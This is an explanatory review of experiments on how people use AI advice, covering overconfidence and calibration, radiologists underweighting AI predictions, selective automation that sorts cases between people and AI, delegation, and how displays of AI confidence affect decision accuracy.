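In the age-guessing experiment by Caplin and colleagues, 79.5% of the 732 participants were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 points. The researchers gave 493 participants AI predictions for half of the photographs and used the other half to measure each person's accuracy and calibration without AI. The other 239 saw no predictions.

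The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone. Its predictions raised people's average accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%, but 68% of the people who received them still did worse than the AI.

Among people of equal skill, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about 1.4 points more from the AI, or 20% of the average benefit. The people who gained most were weak at the task and knew it. Someone one standard deviation below average in skill and one above average in calibration gained nearly 10 points, while someone with high skill and poor calibration gained less than 3 by the same estimates.

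Calibration did not predict accuracy among people who never saw the AI's predictions, as it should have if it were only a proxy for the part of skill that the test missed. The effect of calibration also grew, to 1.8 points, when Caplin and colleagues corrected for measurement error. But they did not manipulate anyone's calibration, so well-calibrated people may have used the AI better for some other reason, such as paying more attention.

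The same caution applies to the study's projection about inequality. The gap in accuracy between people at the 75th and 25th percentiles was 5.8 points without the AI and 3.9 with it. The researchers estimate that it would fall to 2.3 if everyone were perfectly calibrated, because weak performers tend to be the worst calibrated. This assumes that people trained to be well calibrated would gain the same advantage as people who already are. *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, the version since published in *Management Science*, reaches the same conclusions.

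### Accepting wrong advice

Caplin and colleagues also separated the photographs on which the AI was right from those on which it was wrong. When it was right, its predictions raised accuracy by about 14 points. More overconfident people gained less, as one would expect, with the gain falling by 2.5 points for each standard deviation of overconfidence.

The AI's wrong predictions lowered accuracy by about 17 points. People with less confidence relative to their accuracy seemed to lose more accuracy, an extra 1.9 points for each standard deviation, but the standard error was 1.3, so this difference could easily be chance. The experiment had few underconfident people, and the AI was wrong on only about a quarter of the answers. Other results suggest the same pattern, including the correlation between poor calibration and over-reliance that Ma and colleagues found. Underrating oneself probably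 leads people to accept wrong advice, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that overrating oneself does harm.

People who accept wrong advice may have made the same mistake without it, so designers shouldn't attribute every such case to a loss of confidence. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, asked 295 people whether 80 faces were real or synthetic. Each face came with a label, supposedly from an AI or from other people, and half of the labels were wrong. Participants agreed with about 17 of the 40 wrong labels. But people misjudge about a third of such faces without guidance, so they would have agreed with about 13 of the wrong labels anyway. Participants followed labels attributed to an AI about as often as those attributed to people.

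People can also accept wrong advice while rating both themselves and the AI correctly. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, argue that over-reliance is often a form of base-rate neglect, or ignoring how common something is. Suppose 5% of patients have a disease, and an AI flags 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. Out of 1,000 patients, it flags 45 of the 50 who are ill and 95 of the 950 who are well, so only 32% of flagged patients are ill. A doctor who knows that the AI catches 90% of cases may take a flag to mean a 90% chance of disease. Mikhaylova and colleagues suggest asking doctors for the probability of the disease instead of their confidence in a decision, and showing them this calculation. They have not yet tested the idea.

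### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), first released in 2023, reports an experiment that now covers 227 radiologists. They read chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. For each possible abnormality, they gave a probability and said whether they would treat or follow up. The researchers compared these judgements with the pooled opinion of five chest specialists, because many of the conditions have no definitive test.

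The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its predictions moved the radiologists' probability estimates 18% closer to its own but did not make them more accurate on average. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their accuracy. The AI's predictions helped when they indicated with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, and did harm when they were uncertain.

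To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists combine evidence:

log-odds with AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds from own information

Someone who combines the evidence correctly has b and d both equal to 1, provided that "evidence from the AI" includes only what the AI adds to her own information. The estimate of d was close to 1. It would be above 1 for an overconfident group, so these radiologists did not, on average, give their own information too much weight in absolute terms. But b was lower than d, which means they gave the AI too little weight. This is AI neglect, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect.

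Underweighting the AI's prediction can't explain the harm by itself, because someone who gives good evidence too little weight still adjusts their judgement in the right direction, just not far enough. The radiologists also treated the prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray.

Suppose 20% of patients like this one have a disease, and a shadow on the X-ray raises the AI's estimate to 50%. This multiplies the odds by 4, from 1 to 4 to 1 to 1. The radiologist has seen the same shadow but also knows the patient's history, and puts the chance at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If the AI's prediction reflects nothing she missed, she should stay at 10%. If she treats it as new evidence but gives it half weight (b = 0.5), she doubles her odds to 2 to 9, or 18%.

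In this example, neglecting the AI limits her error. If she gave its prediction full weight, she would say 31%, so a campaign to increase trust in the AI would make the error worse. She needs to know which part of the prediction is new to her.

### Professionals and amateurs

The results for radiologists and for people guessing ages suggest that professionals distrust advice even though they judge their own ability accurately, while amateurs accept advice but overrate themselves. An online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky fits the pattern for amateurs, since overconfidence explained more of the participants' neglect of the AI than doubts about the AI did.

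The first half is doubtful. Participants in the radiology experiment gave the AI too little weight, but few expressed distrust of it. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought it was inaccurate and 13% thought it was unlikely to be useful in practice. Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the study, told Radiology Today that radiologists sometimes discount valid AI findings and sometimes defer to the AI too much. Professionals also don't always know how accurate their own judgements are. The internists in Meyer's study were almost as confident on cases they nearly always got wrong as on cases they usually got right.

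Amateurs don't fit the pattern well either. Zonca and colleagues' participants were overconfident and gave too little weight to advisers they knew to be better. Caplin and colleagues didn't measure what participants thought of the AI, so some participants who did worse than the AI may have underrated it as well as overrated themselves.

The experiments also differed in task, feedback and type of AI, and any of these could account for the contrast. Few other studies are available for comparison. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and only two used people with experience of the field or of AI. A designer therefore can't infer from someone's profession why they misuse advice.

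### Finding the cause

A designer can test for confidence errors with a batch of cases whose answers are known. After the batch, the designer asks the person to estimate how many they got right on their own and how many the AI got right, then compares both estimates with the actual counts.

| True accuracy | Doctor's estimate for herself | Doctor's estimate for the AI | Likely mistake | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
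| Doctor 70%, AI 80% | 90% | 80% | Rejects right advice | Overrates herself |
| Doctor 70%, AI 80% | 70% | 60% | Rejects right advice | Underrates the AI |
| Doctor 85%, AI 80% | 70% | 80% | Accepts wrong advice | Underrates herself |
| Doctor 70%, AI 80% | 70% | 80% | Either | Combines the two badly |

A doctor who overrates or underrates herself needs to see her own record, or the system needs to correct her estimates. A doctor who underrates the AI needs to see its record on cases like hers. Overrating the AI and underrating herself will both lead a doctor to rely on it too much, but her second estimate will show which error she made.

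People can correctly estimate their accuracy across a whole batch of cases and still have the wrong level of confidence in individual cases, as the participants who had just seen their own accuracy did. The system should therefore also record the doctor's answer and confidence on each case before it shows her the AI's. If she is overconfident on individual cases, reminding her of her average accuracy will probably help only a little.

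If both her estimates and her case-by-case confidence are sound, the problem is how she combines the evidence, and more information about herself or the AI is unlikely to help. The system could combine the two answers itself or choose which one to use. To estimate the gain, the designer can fit a statistical model that predicts the truth from her first answers and the AI's, then test it on new cases. When Agarwal and colleagues made a calculation of this kind, the AI alone scored 0.85 and the best combination of radiologist and AI scored 0.88, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the difference is that small, even a perfect fix will make the pair only slightly better than the AI alone.

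Several causes can be present at once, and the estimates may be too noisy to separate them. The designer can try one remedy, such as showing the AI's record, on a randomly chosen half of the users. If these users accept more of the AI's right answers than the other half, but no more of its wrong ones, they had probably been underrating it. If they accept more of both, the record has raised their trust without helping them judge when the AI is right.

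## Deciding which cases go to the person, the AI or both

A designer who knows why a doctor misuses an AI's advice may still be unable to correct the problem quickly. Another approach is to change which decisions depend on the doctor. A clinic can leave every case to her, with or without the AI's advice, or let the AI decide every case. It can also use selective automation, in which the AI decides some cases alone and the doctor decides the rest, with or without seeing the AI's output.

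### Why overconfidence can justify bypassing a person

Suppose the AI gives a calibrated probability with each answer, and a doctor combines that probability perfectly with her own judgement. She would depart from the AI's answer only when her own information made a different answer more likely, so on every kind of case she would be right at least as often as the AI. A clinic would therefore never need to bypass her and let the AI decide alone.

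The doctor in the first example is right 70% of the time but thinks she is right 90% of the time. Suppose the AI gives its answer an 80% chance of being right, or odds of 4 to 1, and she disagrees. If her mistakes are independent of the AI's, her disagreement should multiply those odds by 3/7, because she is wrong three times for every seven times she is right. That leaves odds of 12 to 7 in the AI's favour, so she should accept its answer. But because she thinks she is right 90% of the time, she multiplies by 1/9, gets odds of 4 to 9, and overrules the AI.

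| AI's probability for its answer | AI alone | Doctor who knows she is right 70% of the time | Doctor who thinks she is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The doctor's overconfidence reduces accuracy only when the AI's probability is between 70% and 90%. At 60% she should follow her own judgement anyway, and at 95% the AI's probability is high enough that she defers to it despite her overconfidence. If the clinic let the AI decide the cases between 70% and 90%, it would do as well as it would with a perfectly rational doctor, even if she remained overconfident.

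### Finding the cases where people do better

Real people's errors are less tidy than this, so a designer has to measure where people do worse than the AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) develops a method for this and tests it on fact-checking. V(x) is the share of statements people classify correctly when they see a calibrated AI probability x that the statement is true. An AI deciding alone would answer "true" if x is above 0.5 and "false" if it is below, so its probability of being right is the larger of x and 1 − x. The AI should decide alone wherever V(x) is lower than this probability, and people should decide the rest.

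| AI's probability that the statement is true (x) | People who see x are right, V(x) | AI alone is right, max(x, 1 − x) | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.76 | AI |
| 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.57 | Person |
| 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 | AI |

These figures come from the first stage of the experiment, in July 2024, when 1,501 participants each checked 30 statements based on Wikipedia. About 65% of the statements were true. GPT-4o, then a leading model, supplied the probabilities without access to the internet, and the researchers calibrated them. Participants knew this. They could search the web, saw the correct answer after each statement, and earned 35 cents for each correct classification plus a chance of winning $20.

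Participants were right 73.5% of the time and the AI 73.3%, but they did well on different cases. Participants beat the AI when its probability was between 0.33 and 0.69, and did worse outside that range. At 0.5, where the AI could only guess, participants were right 62% of the time. Their own probabilities were too extreme. For example, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true.

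V(x) reflects everything that affects people's accuracy, including what they know, how hard they try and how badly they combine the evidence. A designer can therefore use it without working out why people misuse advice. But the method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on the wording or on how other cases are handled. Under this assumption, a designer can use data from people who saw the AI's probability on every case to predict how accurate they would be under many other arrangements.

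The assumption fails if people and the AI know the same things. Suppose someone has exactly the same information as the AI. If the screen shows 50% because the AI is unsure, she can only guess as well. But if the AI is certain about every statement, half of them are true, and the designer shows 50% for all of them instead of the AI's individual answers, she would get every statement right despite seeing the same number. In the experiment, people's judgements and the AI's were only weakly correlated among true statements (0.13) and among false ones (0.20), probably in part because people could search the web and the AI couldn't.

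### Four arrangements compared

In September 2024, another 2,000 participants each checked 40 statements, eight under each of five arrangements. Agarwal and colleagues had chosen the arrangements using the first-stage data and predicted the accuracy of each. Four arrangements differed in who decided and who saw what. The fifth tested a coarser display of the AI's probability, which did about as well as showing the exact figure.

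| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest with its advice | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without advice | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide every case with advice | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide every case without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, slightly more often than people who had its advice. A company that compared only people with and without the AI would miss this. It would see a gain of 3.5 percentage points from advice and might call the product a success. Selective automation with advice was 2.6 points more accurate than advice on every case and 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance.

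Nearly all the benefit came from sorting. Showing people the AI's probability on the cases they received added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. This makes sense, because the AI sent people the cases where its probability carried little information. Sorting also saved time. Averaged over all statements, including those that no person saw, participants spent about 45 seconds per statement when they decided everything with advice, 20 seconds with sorting and advice, and 16 seconds with sorting alone.

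People who receive a filtered set of cases need to know what is in it. Participants who got no advice on individual statements still knew that 57% of the statements sent to them were true, compared with 65% in the whole collection. Agarwal and colleagues considered a rule under which the AI decides alone only when it puts the chance of "true" above 58%. They predicted that people who knew about the rule would be right on 65.3% of the remaining statements, compared with 61.2% in a calculation that ignored how this knowledge changes people's judgements. By the same reasoning, a radiologist who receives only the scans that software couldn't settle should know how common disease is among them.

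The predictions had some errors. People without AI did 1.6 points better than expected, probably because the statements the AI was sure about were also slightly easier for people. That breaks the assumption behind V(x), though not by enough to change which arrangement was best. People who had advice on every case did 1.2 points worse than in the first stage, for unclear reasons.

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how much accuracy would improve if people decided every case but weighed the evidence better. On the log-odds scale, participants treated their own information as about 1.6 times as strong as it was and the AI's as about 0.8 times as strong. Correcting their overconfidence would add 1.7 points, correcting their neglect of the AI would add 0.1, and combining the two sources perfectly would add 2.2. This analysis requires more assumptions than the comparison of arrangements, including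 that everyone combines evidence in the same way, and the researchers had not registered it in advance. If the estimates are roughly right, sorting the cases improved accuracy about as much as fully correcting overconfidence would. Sorting also did about as well as a formula that merged each person's answer with the AI's, which scored 75.3%.

When the researchers split participants by skill, effort, understanding of the instructions or overconfidence, setting separate thresholds for each group raised predicted accuracy by half a point at most. A designer can therefore estimate V(x) from a whole group instead of giving each person a long test.

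Estimating V(x) takes a lot of data. The first stage produced 45,030 answers. If people are right about 70% of the time, estimating their accuracy in one band of AI probabilities with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,100 answers. A small clinic can't collect nearly that many, but it can tolerate some error in its thresholds. Near the correct threshold, the person and the AI are about equally accurate, so sending a case to the wrong one lowers accuracy only slightly.

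The thresholds won't transfer to other work, because the participants were amateurs checking isolated statements. A doctor who has examined the patient may be more accurate than an AI even when the AI gives a probability of 90%. If so, the clinic should leave those cases with her.

### The same people with a stronger AI

GPT-4o is now an old model. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues predicted what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced it and could search the web. They applied the V(x) they had measured in July 2024 to both models' probabilities for 5,000 of the statements.

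| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides every case | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide every case with advice | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best sorting rule | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases sent to people under that rule | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Giving people the final say on every statement would slightly improve on GPT-4o alone in this sample, but with Sol it would raise the number of mistakes per thousand statements from 136 to 170. The best rule for Sol would still send people about one statement in seven, but this would add less than half a percentage point to overall accuracy. Most of these statements lie close to the thresholds, where people and the AI do almost equally well. On the statements they received, people would be about five percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o but only two or three points more accurate than Sol.

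No participant has checked statements with Sol's help, so these are predictions based on human data collected two years earlier. They assume that people shown a given probability are equally accurate whichever AI produced it. That is doubtful for an AI that can search the web. People beat GPT-4o on uncertain statements partly because they could look things up, but Sol may have already read the same pages and found them inconclusive, so people's advantage on those statements could be smaller than predicted, or they may have none. But people might also defer more to a model with a better reputation, which would reduce the harm they do when they decide every case.

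Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the reference answer, and judged the reference answer wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. If that small sample is typical, Sol's true error rate is closer to 5% than to 14%, which leaves even fewer errors for people to correct.

### Earlier and later studies of people working with AI

Many other experiments have found that people with AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

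The average includes both gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 standard deviations short of the AI. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following the AI. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

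In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The results are therefore mostly evidence about AI advice, and they don't show that dividing the work fails. Only three experiments fixed in advance which parts of a task the person and the AI would do. Their average result was positive but far too uncertain to show whether dividing the work helps.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked at generative AI instead. They used AI agents to find the studies and extract the results, and checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Across 420 papers, people with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, though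 this comparison uses only 171 of the 1,955 results. Results were better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, but those experiments may have differed in other ways.

Other recent work is more favourable to combining people and AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, and that they did better than they had on their own, even on questions GPT-4o could not solve by itself. The paper attributes this partly to users drawing out useful answers and checking them for errors. People who can question an AI may get more from it than people who see one number and must accept or reject it.

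The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Participants typically had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no information about whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included feedback on outcomes. With feedback, the person and AI together performed 0.12 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone, and without it they performed 0.17 worse, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers, at 0.30 better with feedback and 0.31 worse without it.

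No experiment in that set varied only the feedback, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. Even if feedback helps, it is not enough on its own. The fact-checkers and the people who judged moving dots received it after every answer, and both groups still did worse than an adviser they could have copied.

### When people choose what to delegate

A designer could let the person decide who handles each case, since she may know things about it that the AI doesn't. This works only if she can recognise the cases she is likely to get wrong. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people can. Online participants labelled 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing from ten labels each time. Some could hand any photograph to an image-recognition network. These participants knew how accurate the network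 was but did not see its answer, and they earned 5 cents for each correct label, whether they or the network supplied it.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People, who may delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI, which delegates to people | 87.0% |

People were 2.3 points more accurate when they could delegate to the AI, but the difference could be chance, and they were still less accurate than the AI. The AI gained ten points by passing a photograph to a person whenever its estimated chance of being right was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. Accuracy would have been about 90% if someone had always known whether the person or the AI was right.

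People delegated almost none of the photographs that everyone could label correctly, so they recognised the easy ones. They delegated about 18% of those that seven in ten people could label correctly, but also only about 18% of the hardest ones, which suggests they couldn't tell difficult photographs from nearly impossible ones.

In a second experiment, the researchers told some participants to delegate whenever they were less than certain. For others, the system delegated these cases automatically. Compared with letting people choose freely, the instructions added 1.9 points, which could be due to chance, and automatic delegation added 2.7. Neither group did reliably better than the AI alone. Participants generally followed the instructions and seemed willing to use the AI. Fügener and colleagues conclude that the obstacle was participants' poor knowledge of their own ability. The AI estimated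 its own accuracy better. Its estimated chances of being right averaged 76.9%, and it was right 77% of the time.

The 87% figure needs some caution because the researchers calculated it afterwards, by pairing the AI's answers with those of people who had labelled all 100 photographs. Nobody worked through a pile of only the AI's difficult cases, which might be tiring or discouraging. Having only ten labels may also have helped, as the network had apparently learned to choose among 1,000. Somewhat reassuringly, the review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) cites an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which people performed better and were more satisfied when an AI delegated cases to them, whether or not they knew it was doing so.

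People deciding what to delegate can also judge an AI's ability on one task by its errors on another. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) had 611 participants predict how much water two imaginary crops would need. Participants received a good rule of thumb for the easy crop and had to learn about the difficult one from experience. They could make each prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. When the AI made systematic errors on the difficult crop, people delegated less on the easy one, even though the AI's predictions for that crop were still the best available. When it made systematic errors on the easy crop, they could become more willing to use it on the difficult one. A hospital that introduces one AI for several kinds of scan should therefore expect its failures on one kind to affect how doctors use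 it on the others. Separate records for each kind might help, but the experiment didn't test that.

An AI can sort cases well only if it is more likely to be right when it is confident. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an AI split each question into smaller tasks and sent people the ones it was unsure about. On questions that required looking up several facts, it sent people almost half of the tasks, and the combination did better than either people or the AI alone. On two tests of detecting deception, the AI was confident about nearly everything and sent people 4% of the tasks or fewer, and the method failed. Before adopting a sorting rule, a designer should check that the AI's confident answers are more accurate than its unsure ones on the relevant kind of case.

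### Reasons to keep a person in charge

All these comparisons count right answers, but people may want a human to decide for other reasons. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in a psychology magazine, accepts that people often make an accurate AI's decisions worse, but says that removing people is undesirable and often ethically unacceptable. The fact-checking results suggest that giving a person the final say lowered accuracy by about one point with GPT-4o in the second stage, and would lower it by more than three with Sol. A reason that justified the loss of accuracy in 2024 may not justify it when the AI is much better.

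Some decisions have no right answer, so V(x) can't be measured for them. Two doctors may agree that a frail patient has a 70% chance of surviving an operation but disagree about whether she should have it, because they weigh a longer life against months of pain differently. That decision should belong to a person, preferably the patient. This doesn't justify letting a doctor replace the AI's 70% with her own 90%, because survival estimates can be checked against outcomes, and a clinic can assign them to the person or AI that makes them best. Fact-checking can be divided in a similar way. Agarwal and colleagues used politically neutral statements, but a newsroom checking a claim that a tax is fair would first have to separate the facts in it from the values.

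Accountability is harder. People harmed by a decision want someone who can explain it and answer for it, and In-Mind's article points out that the human decision-maker often carries the legal and ethical responsibility. It also suggests that this responsibility encourages people to override the AI, because just approving its answers feels wrong. The patient may then have someone to hold responsible but receive a worse decision. A clinic could instead make named people responsible for the sorting rule and its results, and let any patient ask a doctor to reconsider. Whether this is allowed depends partly on the law. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk uses. Oversight need not mean deciding every case, but a designer should take legal advice before relying on that distinction.

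Conditions can also change after the designer has set the thresholds. If a hospital buys a new scanner or a new disease appears, the AI may make confident errors, and under selective automation no person would review them. Agarwal and colleagues note that a designer can recalibrate the AI when conditions shift slowly, but that requires new cases with known outcomes. A doctor with the final say might notice a sudden change sooner, but the AI's wrong predictions misled many people in the age-guessing experiment, so she might also miss it.

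Random checks offer more dependable protection. Suppose the AI has been wrong on 5% of the cases it decides alone, and each month the hospital checks the true outcome of 100 of them, chosen at random. The hospital would expect to find about 5 errors, give or take 2. If the error rate rose to 15%, it would find about 15 and would probably notice within a month. This works only where outcomes are known quickly. Where they take years, there is a stronger case for having a person judge more of the cases the AI is confident about, provided she does so before seeing its answer.

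The last reason is that people may lose skills they no longer use. A radiologist who never reads routine scans may become worse at difficult ones, and she couldn't take over if the AI failed. The experiments described here can't show how large this risk is, because most lasted a single session, and Vaccaro and colleagues say that their 2026 results don't establish any effect on learning or retained skill. But the hospital can keep her in practice without giving her the final say, by having her read a random 5% of the routine scans without help and still acting on the AI's answer. If it acted on hers instead, and the gap in accuracy were as large as the one between unaided fact-checkers and Sol (68.9% against 86.4%), overall accuracy on routine scans would fall by about 0.9 percentage points.

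## Choosing how the AI expresses its own confidence

When a person makes the final decision, the designer still has to choose what the screen shows beside the AI's answer. The designer could show no confidence, a calibrated probability, or a coarse signal such as red, yellow or green. The designer could also deliberately exaggerate or soften the probability, or list several plausible answers instead of one. Each choice reduces some human errors and makes others worse.

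### Confidence worth showing

No display of confidence helps much if the AI is as confident when wrong as when right. Li and Steyvers measured how much this matters with 110 people, who judged which of four colours was most common among dots moving down a screen. After answering, each participant saw the answer and confidence of one of five simulated AIs, could revise their own answer, and then learned the correct one. The area under the Type 2 ROC curve measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination.

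| AI's accuracy | AI's discrimination | People's accuracy before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The last AI was slightly less accurate than the people it advised, yet they gained 21 points from it. Someone who could tell exactly when that AI was right would take its 55 right answers out of 100 and answer the other 45 herself. She would get about 57% of those right, for a total of about 81. The groups were small, with 21 to 23 people each, but the pattern fits the theory.

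A designer who chooses between AI models on accuracy alone may therefore pick the less useful one. Li and Steyvers also examined 102 variants of older open language models. On a reading comprehension test, accuracy and discrimination usually rose together (a correlation of 0.84), but there were exceptions.

### Five displays for two doctors

Suppose an AI's cases fall into three equal groups, on which it is right 95%, 80% and 65% of the time, and it can tell which group a case belongs to. Two doctors use it. One is right 70% of the time but always reports 90% confidence. The other is right 85% of the time but always reports 70% confidence. Each doctor's accuracy is the same in all three groups, and each follows whichever answer has the higher stated confidence, their own or the AI's.

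| Display | What the screen shows | Overconfident doctor's accuracy | Underconfident doctor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence for single cases | Overall accuracy of 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Calibrated probability | 95%, 80%, 65% | 78% | 87% |
| Two colours | Green, green, red | 70% | 87% |
| Exaggerated probability | 99%, 92%, 75% | 82% | 80% |
| Softened probability | 83%, 68%, 58% | 70% | 88% |

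(The exaggerated figures multiply the AI's log-odds by 1.75, and the softened ones by 0.55. The doctors know that green answers are right about 88% of the time.)

Leaving out the AI's confidence prevents a high figure from making a wrong answer more convincing. But the doctor then has to treat all the AI's answers alike, so this display makes sense mainly when the AI's confidence does almost nothing to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Showing a calibrated probability lets the doctor rely on some answers more than others, and both doctors do better with it. It doesn't correct their errors in judging themselves, so the first still overrules the AI on the middle third and the second still defers to it there.

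Exaggerating the AI's confidence counters people's overconfidence and AI neglect, while softening it counters their underconfidence. Researchers have also used softened figures for a separate purpose, to teach people better calibration. In the example, each distortion raises one doctor to her best achievable accuracy but lowers the other's accuracy by seven or eight points compared with the calibrated figure. A designer who applies one distortion to a whole staff therefore needs to know that nearly everyone errs in the same direction.

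### Colours and labels

A coarse signal counters the tendency of people to interpret the same percentage differently. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, note that some earlier studies treated 75% as high confidence and others as medium. However, a coarse signal also loses detail. In the example, green covers both answers that are right 95% of the time and answers that are right 80% of the time, and the overconfident doctor ignores both. The loss can be small if the boundaries between signal levels lie where the best decision changes. In the fact-checking experiment, a coarse display did about as well as the exact probability.

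An AI's confidence labels can greatly affect how much its advice helps people. Fregosi and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. A scripted AI gave advice that was right on half of the puzzles and labelled its confidence high, medium or low. The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label matched the answer (high on a right one, low on a wrong one), but by 2 points when the labels were reversed.

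According to the reported odds, when a participant's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, the participant's final answer was still wrong about 35% of the time if the AI's confidence label was high, and about 86% of the time if it was low. When the participant's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, the final answer was wrong about 32% of the time with a high label and about 12% of the time with a low one.

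Fregosi and colleagues set each label according to whether the answer was right, which no working system could do. Their comparison of "calibrated" and "miscalibrated" labels is therefore a comparison of excellent and reversed discrimination. The two conditions also used different puzzles, in a fixed order. No group saw percentages or an AI without labels, so the results can't show whether labels work better than either.

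### Short lists of answers

When a question has many possible answers, the screen can show a prediction set, a list that contains the right answer in a chosen share of cases. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives the example of a system that narrows a diagnosis to "B or D" with 95% confidence. In a simple version of the method, the designer finds the threshold that the AI's probability for the true diagnosis met or exceeded in 95% of past cases. If that threshold is 12%, the screen lists every disease to which the AI gives a probability of at least 12%. The 95% guarantee holds on average, as long as new cases resemble the old ones.

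A list of possible answers counters the habit of settling on one answer early and then looking for reasons to believe it, but the list can get long. At a confidence level of 100%, it has to include every possible answer. Lists also grow when the AI knows less. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) tested two versions of a model that helps make decisions in scientific work. Both produced lists that contained the right option about 97% of the time, but the better-informed version listed 1.5 options on average and the other listed 3.6.

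The best length for a list of possible answers depends on the reader. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates an expert who recognises the right answer whenever it is on the list, and a guesser who picks from the list at random. If a four-item list contains the right answer 96% of the time, the expert is right 96% of the time and the guesser 24%. If a two-item list contains it 90% of the time, the expert is right 90% of the time and the guesser 45%. Lists can also be good on average but poor for rare diseases. An adjusted method in the same paper improved the simulated user's accuracy on the worst-served categories but slightly reduced it on the best-served ones.

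*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) reports that in earlier work, people given an AI's list of possible answers classified images and other items better than either the person or the model alone. The paper's own results come from simulations with recorded expert answers, in which the lists helped select which experts to consult on each item. The method offers little for yes-or-no questions, because an uncertain AI would just list both answers.

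### Making the AI look surer than it is

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou ran the best-known experiment on exaggerated confidence, reported in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022). They asked people to date paintings, identify cities from photographs, spot sarcasm and guess incomes from census data. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, which was right about 80% of the time. People were right 64% to 73% of the time alone and 74% to 77% with the unaltered advice, so they would have done better by copying it.

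The researchers found that people left their response unchanged after about half of the advice. They trained a small neural network to predict whether a person would change their response and by how much, then searched for the adjustment to the AI's stated confidence that would lead these simulated people to the best final answers. The resulting adjustment made the AI look more confident throughout, turning even a slight preference into a confident one. New participants then saw either the original or the exaggerated confidence figures, chosen at random. The exaggerated figures raised accuracy in nearly every task. *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), an account by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), puts the gains at about 2 to 6 percentage points.

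These gains depended on the AI being more accurate than the people. In the researchers' simulations, exaggeration added 0.7 points when the advice was right 75% of the time and 3.1 points when it was right 85% of the time. With an AI that good, though, a clinic might gain more by letting it decide some cases alone.

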